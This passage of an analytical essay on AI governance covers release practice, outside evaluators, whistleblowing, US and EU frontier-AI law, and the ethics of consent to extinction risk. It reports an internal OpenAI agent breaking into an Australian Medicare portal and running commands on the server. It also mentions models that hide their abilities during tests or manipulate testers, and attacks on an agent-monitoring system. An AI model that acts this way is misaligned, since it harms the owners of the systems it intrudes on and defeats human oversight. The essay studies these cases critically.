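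The change became visible in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for spam and fake news, so it released only a small version at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, and that of the May version 6.07. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

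Critics called the delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt, and by August 2019 two graduate students had built a copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. In hindsight, GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage. But the staged release was reasonable practice for a model that might be dangerous, because it gave people nine months to study GPT-2 before it became impossible to withdraw, and it had almost no downside.

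OpenAI kept later models on its own computers, where customers could use them without getting the weights. In 2023 its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Both reasons favor secrecy for a company that wants to keep its lead, so it is hard to tell how much safety influenced the decision. One test is whether the company is equally reluctant to disclose information that would embarrass it without helping anyone copy the model.

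The retreat was only partial. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, after its staff tried to train one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. METR advised on those experiments and later published its recommendations and what OpenAI did about them.

### Who checks the risk estimates

Publishing a risk estimate helps outsiders only if somebody can check it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR an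 argument to criticise.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) stated at the top of the published summary that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary. Readers of such a summary can't know what it would have included without these restrictions.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including trends in their pace of progress. METR wrote each company a private report, then a public one that included non-public facts only if the companies had approved them. This arrangement addresses Bostrom's worry about races fairly well, because rivals needn't see each other's figures. But it also lets each company decide what the public may know, even when the secret is embarrassing rather than dangerous.

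### Staff who want to speak

Employees may notice a problem long before an evaluator arrives. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, said the company had never taken anyone's shares back, and dropped the terms.

Thirteen current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter that June called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four promises:

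- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to punish employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The last promise is the hardest for a company to accept, since an employee might misjudge a risk and give away a real secret. To limit that danger, the signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and first raise concerns through a proper anonymous channel, if one exists.

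California adopted part of this in SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They must reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but the work need not break any law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Other staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

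The special protection in SB 53 does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. The gap became relevant in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones. If so, the dismissals have made it harder for evaluators to learn from the people who know most.

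### What the law requires

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security from these documents, but must describe what they removed and why. Every three months, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, withheld from the public, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

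New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's law but gives developers less time to report incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

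| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

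California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell an authority able to respond.

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum penalty is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. A frontier developer could easily afford $1 million, so the American laws depend more on bad publicity and on making it illegal for a company to publish a false statement about its risks.

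Neither American law expressly requires a developer to publish how much of its research is now done by AI, although this is the trend that matters most to the argument for an intelligence explosion. A regulator may learn something about it from the summaries of internal risks, but the public depends on what companies choose to reveal.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

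OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent tried the Medicare portal and found it could run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

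| Australian date, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI couldn't disclose a breach it didn't know about, so the first 54 days were a failure of monitoring. It found the breach only by looking back through billions of agent runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had been validating and investigating the facts. That would justify a cautious first message, but the hole was apparently still open, and anyone else could have used it in the meantime.

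The message then went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Although the message offered a briefing and supporting evidence, a company worried about an intrusion into a foreign government could reasonably have phoned.

The Australian government was also slow. Its officials took nine days to tell the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator, and the messages show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the inquiry would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion. Ministers called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The case is therefore a fairly easy test, because there was no disaster to contain while the email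 went unread.

The new AI laws probably wouldn't have made OpenAI act any faster. SB 53 counts an incident as critical mainly if it causes death or injury, involves a catastrophe, or shows a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires much worse harm. Even if the laws had applied, OpenAI would have reported to California or Brussels, and neither law gives the victim abroad a right to be told. A useful amendment would require a developer that discovers its AI has entered a system without permission to notify the system's owner within, say, three days. This would not reveal anything that helps a rival.

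Notifying each victim separately would still not reveal the pattern, because each might learn of only one incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

### Outside evaluators as near-employees

Evaluators who work inside a company could see such a pattern early. In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

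Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. The group was right to worry, because a firm that hopes to sell a client's products has a motive not to alarm the client's customers.

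The next appointment was much stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had received company laptops, office space and access comparable to its own risk assessment staff's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the METR team can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that the redactions cover material such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also encourages staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

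So Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator. But redactions can still matter a great deal, as they did in METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks, but those inspectors have legal authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

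- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI admits that this is narrower than METR had proposed.
- Transluce spends six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
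- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

This is useful work by capable people, but it isn't what Altman promised. None of the four groups has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff who haven't been approved. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

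OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also has real secrets to protect. Still, the restriction on conversations is hard to defend on those grounds, because a company can forbid an evaluator to publish a trade secret without choosing which engineers the evaluator meets. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's control over the assessors. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

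Short visits can still find problems. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had discovered several new weaknesses. A narrow assignment works well for finding weaknesses, because a single successful attack shows that one exists. Showing that a model has never tried to subvert its developer is much harder, because the evidence could be in whatever the assessors weren't allowed to see. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assessment, and that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

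## Consent and the level of risk a team may impose, 2010 to 2026

Outside evaluators can find out how dangerous a project is and tell the public, but people who hear about a risk haven't necessarily agreed to it. Nobody has asked the girl in Azerbaijan whether she accepts the risk, and it isn't obvious how anyone could get an answer from all eight billion people in her position. A team that goes ahead without their permission needs some other justification for endangering them, and some idea of how much danger is too much.

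### The taxi and the bridge

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a family of three in the back of a taxi. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He sees three differences, and thinks each of them gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has:

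- The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model.
- The crash would kill four people. An AI that took control of the world could kill eight billion, and perhaps the rest of the biosphere.
- The driver at least asked. Altman has asked hardly anyone.

The difference in stakes supports Häggström's argument less than he suggests, because the possible benefits are larger too. Someone with 40 years left to live who accepts a 1% chance of immediate death loses nearly five months of life on average. Five minutes is far too little to get in return. But an AI that cured most diseases might add much more than five months to the average person's life, and many people would then find the gamble reasonable.

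Häggström could reply that the driver can simply wait for the bridge to come down. Most of what AI promises would also still be available later, so for most people the gain from taking the risk now is only that the benefits arrive sooner. (People who would die in the meantime lose more than that.)

OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's essay, and no catastrophe followed. This is weak evidence against his argument, since a driver who jumps a bridge at these odds lands safely 99 times in 100.

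Häggström concludes that the leading companies act impermissibly when they build ever more powerful AIs without a meaningful guarantee that these won't kill everyone. He puts the burden of proof on the developers and doubts that their safety tests can meet it. No finite number of tests covers everything users will try. A model that recognises a test can hide its abilities. Staff also have to run a model to test it, so a dangerously manipulative model could start by manipulating them.

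This is a demanding standard. No finite trial covers everything a new drug might do either, yet regulators approve drugs. But a bad drug harms some of the people who take it, and the regulator can then withdraw it.

### Eight thousand expected deaths

Häggström doesn't ask for zero risk. Even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off events that lead to a world war, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914. He wouldn't object to GPT-5 if its chance of ending civilisation were 10⁻³⁰.

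A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone is a harder case. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström considers far too many for a single technical product. If we also count the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future, a cautious estimate of Bostrom's, the figure rises to 10 billion. Häggström has some sympathy for this second calculation but now thinks it an impractical detour, because he sees little point in arguing about people a million years from now when the AI may kill everyone in the discussion by 2030.

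He doesn't treat even the 8,000 as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. Hansson (2004) gives one reason for doubt in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. A government that chooses the seat-belt rule with the fewest expected deaths can be confident that fewer people will die, because chance differences average out over thousands of accidents. That confidence isn't justified for a single decision. Suppose one option has a 0.1% chance of killing 50 people and another has a 10% chance of killing one. The first has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but nobody choosing once can know that it will lead to fewer actual deaths.

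Hansson adds that some disasters, such as nuclear war, are too large to average out, however many decisions we group together. Extinction is plainly one of them. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, but the actual toll would be either zero or eight billion. The expected number still shows that the risk isn't negligible, and Häggström gives it serious weight, but it isn't enough to determine how large a benefit would justify the risk.

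Expected value also leaves out who bears the risk. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so expected value favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse because sending the repairman would be unfair to him. Extinction, by contrast, threatens everyone equally, including the team. The risk is still unfair to the girl because the team chose it for her and expects to profit from it, while she may gain little.

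### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter". This is the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang and how consciousness arises. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2%. Aaronson was then working on AI safety at OpenAI while on leave from his university.

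Häggström describes the parameter more broadly, as the extinction risk below which Aaronson would see no good reason to halt AI development. Aaronson hopes that AI will help with other dangers, such as climate change, but his original bargain was only about knowledge. Some readers also took the 2% as his estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he replied that he had never said so, then put the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2% as well. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going on "with extreme caution".

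Aaronson's limit of 2% would forbid what several companies are doing if their leaders' own estimates are right. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% is 5 to 12.5 times that limit. One of Aaronson's readers thought no reasonable estimate could be below 30%. If that reader is right, Aaronson should want to stop too.

Häggström mainly warns about using the parameter one model at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The risks accumulate like the mistakes of teams that can each act alone. For 35 independent releases at 2% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%.

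| Number of releases | 2% risk each | 0.1% risk each | One-in-a-million risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 35 | 51% | 3.4% | 0.0035% |
| 100 | 87% | 9.5% | 0.01% |

To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2%, each could have a risk of only about 0.058%, or one in 1,700.

The releases may not be independent. If all 35 models depend on the same safety method, and the only danger is that this method doesn't work, the total risk could be as low as 2%. But later models are more capable, so the risk may grow with each release.

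Either way, a limit on risk protects people only if it covers the whole series of models. Aaronson was offering to accept a 2% risk once, in exchange for all the answers, and a single new model delivers very few of them. The limit would also have to cover every company's models together, and nobody has the job of dividing it among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

### The Compton constant

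A risk limit is useful only if there is an estimate to compare with it. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. They named it after Arthur Compton, the physicist said to have accepted a tiny risk of igniting the atmosphere. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He told the newspaper it wasn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for international safety rules.

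The name is a little unfortunate, since Compton may have made up his own number, and it is unclear whether anyone can do better for AI. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and also that he really puts the existential threat above 50%. The two figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because the second has no time limit, but a government could hardly base a safety rule on them. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson joked that he had reached 2% by taking the geometric mean of what two groups of friends would consider sane, about 50% and about 0.1%. The arithmetic is correct (√(0.5 × 0.001) is roughly 0.022), but little else supports the figure.

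Häggström puts the current risk well into double digits. A reader of his newsletter complained that such claims come without a calculation that others could check and update. The reader added that Häggström had explained elsewhere that if he gave one, critics might refute it and conclude that the risk was low. Critics do argue this way in public, but a developer could use the same excuse for not showing how it reached a reassuring number.

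Tegmark's proposal is worth following even if the numbers are poor, because other people can see which assumptions to challenge when a calculation is written down. But the companies would choose the assumptions and have a great deal of money at stake, so a low number would be weak evidence even if they all agreed on it.

People also have to make decisions without a probability they can trust. Hansson says this is normal, since exact probabilities are mostly found in textbook examples with dice and coins. In his example, a man opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows it is empty. If his friend then asks to point it at the man's head and pull the trigger, the man can sensibly refuse. He has learned nothing new about the revolver, but he has much more to lose if he is wrong. Similarly, a team may have enough evidence to call a model safe in a research paper but not enough to risk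 everyone's life on it.

### Why medical consent does not scale

Medicine has the best-developed rules about who may expose whom to danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* traces the consent requirement in research to the Nuremberg Code, a response to cruel Nazi experiments under which the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". In ordinary treatment, informed consent replaced the idea that the doctor knows best. Asveld (2006) explains in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* that some people have proposed using informed consent to make the risks of new technology legitimate too.

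A patient who refuses an operation stops only her own, but if everyone affected by a superintelligence project could refuse, one person could stop it for everyone. Even if only one person in a million objected, 8,000 people would each have a veto. Hansson points out that the same rule would let anyone stop her neighbours from driving or heating their houses with coal, and calls the result "a society of stalemates". But Häggström reports that Hansson would not call anything less than a veto informed consent, because some people couldn't opt out.

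A veto also protects people only from what others do, so a man with a fatal illness can't use one to make the team continue. Babies can't consent at all, and many adults would have no realistic chance of understanding the risk. Patients can usually discuss other treatments with their doctor, but the public would probably see a finished plan and have to accept or reject it.

Aaronson doubts that it makes sense to demand permission for new technology. When people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release its models, he asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. He also asks what right anyone has to take AI away now that people have used it. He is right that we would have no cars if everyone had a veto over new technology. But nobody expected the first cars to kill everyone, and Aaronson himself wouldn't want these answers if extinction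 followed immediately.

### Elections and polls

Häggström accepts that medical consent doesn't fit projects of this size and wants democratic consent from the whole population instead. He argues that even if AI never kills anyone, the companies' plans would upset the labour market and transform society, and that it seems unjust to do that without asking people. Proper consent would need an election in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he saw neither condition met in 2025.

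The main difficulty is deciding who votes. The leading developers are mostly American, and Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. An American election could give these companies a mandate at home, but a girl in Azerbaijan would have no say in it. A vote of all humanity would include her, but no institution exists to hold one. Even if one did, a majority that wanted the benefits could outvote her, and she would still bear the risk.

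Polls are the nearest thing to a vote so far, and Häggström takes them as evidence of a "silent majority" in the West for slowing down. In January 2025 YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. It found that 60% would support outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until they could prove it safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

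Random sampling error for surveys this large is only about two percentage points, too little to explain the majorities. The framing of the questions matters more, because both sponsors want to stop superintelligence, and a pollster who first mentioned cures for cancer, or the chance that China would build it anyway, might well get different results. The American figure also combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was proven safe, and the two groups would disagree as soon as a developer claimed to have that proof.

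Poll results like these are good evidence against a developer's claim that the public wants it to hurry, and they give a government a reason to act. But even a large majority in favour of the work couldn't authorise a team to put everyone at risk, because most respondents answer quickly without studying the evidence, and 2,000 Americans can't consent on behalf of a village in Azerbaijan. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 says a ban should not be lifted until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe.

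### If the machine can persuade people

Consent matters only if people could have refused. Häggström worries that an AI could manipulate the staff who test it. Such an AI might also manipulate voters.

If voters left to themselves would approve 80% of safe projects and 20% of dangerous ones, their approval is decent evidence of safety, because they are four times as likely to approve a safe project. But if the developer's AI campaigns so effectively that voters approve 99% of both kinds, their approval is no longer evidence of safety, and it is hard to say that they could have refused.

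A persuasive AI could also improve consent by clearly explaining the risks to people who would never read a technical report. But voters may be unable to tell a good explanation from a manipulative one, especially if the AI comes from the developer with the most to gain. Holding the vote before such systems exist would avoid this problem, but voters would know less about what they were approving. A government would therefore have to choose between better-informed consent and consent that is more clearly free.

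### What people would agree to

Hansson sees a problem with relying on what everyone would consent to after careful thought when nobody can get their actual consent: reasonable people follow different rules for dealing with risk. John Rawls thought that people behind his veil of ignorance would choose whatever made the worst outcome as good as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average outcome. Given a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of curing most disease, Rawls's rule would probably lead them to refuse and Harsanyi's might lead them to accept. We could assume that everyone follows the same rule, but then that rule would determine the answer and the imagined consent would add nothing.

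Hansson's own proposal starts from each person's right not to be endangered by others' actions. This right can't be absolute, and he sees no way for a theory of rights to set the probability below which it stops applying. (The philosopher Robert Nozick noted that a tradition that forbids stealing even a pin sets no minimum size of harm, so it can hardly ignore harms because they are improbable.) Hansson therefore asks when others may override the right, and improves his answer in stages.

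People can fairly impose risks on each other if each benefits from the exchange. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each benefits from being able to drive. The risks exchanged can also differ, as when someone lives near a factory whose product she never buys, and buys things from another factory that endangers somebody else. A greater benefit to just anyone isn't enough, because a factory could then poison its neighbours as long as its customers gained more. But if every risky act had to benefit the person it endangered, she could stop any stranger's car whose journey did nothing for her.

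Even a system that benefits everyone can be unfair to some people. Hansson imagines a society in which the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore proposes a rule, which he calls preliminary, that others may expose a person to risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

Hansson's rule is the most promising of the substitutes for consent, since it allows ordinary life to go on while requiring a justification to each person. An AI project would find it hard to satisfy at present. The girl may benefit from foreign medicines and software, but she has no guaranteed share of the gains from superintelligence and poses no comparable risk to anyone in California. A guaranteed share would help, but it wouldn't be enough if the chance of extinction were so high that she would be better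 off without the project. The rule also doesn't set a maximum risk, and people would still need to agree on who decides whether the system is fair.

### Judging before or after the outcome

Contractualists also hold that each person is owed a justification. They disagree about whether to judge her complaint by her prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by what happens to her (*ex post*), and the choice matters greatly for AI.

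Suppose the girl has 65 years left to live and gains nothing from the project. A man with a fatal illness has one year left, and success would give him another 20. If *p* is the chance that the project kills everyone, then:

- The girl loses 65*p* years on average if the project goes ahead.
- The man loses 20 − 21*p* years on average if it doesn't. (He too would die in the catastrophe, so his expected gain shrinks as *p* rises.)

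At a 1% risk, she loses about eight months on average if the project goes ahead, and he loses nearly 20 years if it is banned. Judged before the outcome is known, his complaint is stronger until the risk reaches about 23%. Contractualists compare complaints one by one, so it doesn't matter that billions of people are in her position and perhaps only a few in his. The theory would therefore let one dying man justify a risk that even many AI developers would consider outrageous, although it seemed to protect outsiders.

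If we judge afterwards and ignore how unlikely the catastrophe was, we reach the opposite result. In the worst case she has lost 65 years, so her complaint prevails even if the risk was one in 10³⁰. This standard would forbid the project, along with everyday acts such as crossing the street.

Contractualists can avoid the first result by saying that it is worse for a team to kill someone than to leave him without a cure. They could also point out that he wants a cure, which may not require superintelligence. Both replies are sensible, but they depend on moral judgements that the comparison doesn't include.

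Both ways of judging also work poorly in ordinary cases. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that judging beforehand gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are and allows objectionable rules. A rule that picks a few people by lottery for deadly medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, so nobody has a strong complaint before the draw. Once we know a victim's name, she has an overwhelming complaint, though the experiment is no worse than before. Suikkanen prefers to judge by the harms that actually occur, but also to count the risks people have to live under. The girl would then have a complaint about living under the threat, even if the machine turned out well.

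*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that a low probability of harm weakens a complaint only if the probability is objective, rather than a reflection of someone's ignorance. Suppose a man offers his guests pills from a jar and thinks there is a 1% chance that all of them are poisonous. Either every pill is poisonous or none is, so the 1% describes only what he knows. A finished AI may be like that jar. If its goals are already dangerous, the team can't weaken the girl's complaint by saying that it thought this unlikely. This seems fair to her, but it gives the team little guidance, because the team can't tell how strong her complaint is without knowing whether the AI is safe.

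### The right to life and the precautionary principle

Human rights law already requires governments to protect people from some dangers that private companies create. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, gives everyone a right to life. In 2018 the UN committee that monitors the treaty said that states must act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats to people abroad from companies' activities on the state's territory. That describes the girl's situation well, but the committee's interpretations aren't binding, and the United States has long denied that the treaty protects people outside its territory.

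The European Convention on Human Rights has stronger enforcement. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life, partly because nobody had told the residents of the danger. A government that ignored credible warnings about an AI project might be in a similar position.

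Azerbaijan ratified the convention in 2002, so the girl could in principle take her own government to the court. But her government doesn't control OpenAI, and the United States isn't a party to the convention. She might also struggle to show that a danger that threatens everyone affects her in particular. In 2024 the court ruled that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change, but it accepted the case only from an association of older women and turned away the four women who had applied as individuals.

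The precautionary principle deals with unproven dangers. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Hansson similarly argues that scientists rightly demand strong proof before they put a claim in a textbook, but a government that waited for that much proof of every danger would often act too late. Stricter versions of the principle forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe, which is close to what Häggström asks of AI developers.

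Precaution can also do harm. Aaronson gives the example of activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They thought they were preventing disasters, but in his view they made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and so contributed to climate change. Similarly, many people might die waiting for cures delayed by an unnecessary ban on superintelligence. But the survivors could still recognise the mistake and lift the ban, which is the best reason to be more cautious about extinction than about other risks.

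### Whether extinction draws attention from present harms

Some critics think this discussion is a distraction. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) reports that Aaronson once said the people who work on AI ethics and those who work on AI safety "despise each other". He described the ethics camp as worried about bias, misinformation and corporate greed, and the safety camp as worried about the end of life on Earth.

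Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, though it accepts that they will eventually need to deal with the risk of extinction. Its premise is that companies are nowhere near building AI that could threaten humanity. That has become harder to believe since AI began leading a quarter of the research at one frontier developer and an agent broke into a government website on its own initiative.

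Attention is limited, and a politician who has just given a speech about extinction may feel that he has done enough about AI. Aaronson also warns that if people call every rude or mistaken chatbot a dangerous alignment failure, the public will soon stop listening. But concerns about present harms and about extinction often lead to the same demands. Outside testing, incident reports and liability would help people rejected by a biased hiring program, and would also help prevent worse harms. Aaronson found it ironic that two camps with so little in common had both come to want generative AI shut down.

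The argument about consent also doesn't depend on superintelligence being possible. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build it, but thinks the attempt can hurt people. If he is right, the girl in Azerbaijan is in no danger of extinction from their work, but a clerk who loses her job to their software could still object that nobody asked for her consent.

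## Safety promises and how they were kept, 2022 to 2026

A developer that hasn't asked outsiders for permission can at least tell them in advance when it will hold back. Since 2023 the leading developers have written such rules for themselves, usually called safety frameworks. In 2026 their models began to cross the thresholds in those rules, so we can compare what the companies promised with what they did.

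### How a safety framework works

The frameworks differ in detail, but most follow the same steps.

1. The developer lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.
2. For each ability it sets a threshold, usually by describing what a model at that level could do.
3. It tests each new model against the thresholds, ideally before releasing it.
4. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add safeguards before going further. If it can't make them good enough, it must stop.

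Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. OpenAI tested its models in four areas: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which includes doing AI research. It rated the risk in each area as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and the highest of the four became the model's overall rating, so a model rated Critical for hacking was Critical overall even if it was Low in the other three. This is sensible, because low risk in other areas doesn't make a model's hacking less dangerous.

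The thresholds describe abilities rather than harm already done. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

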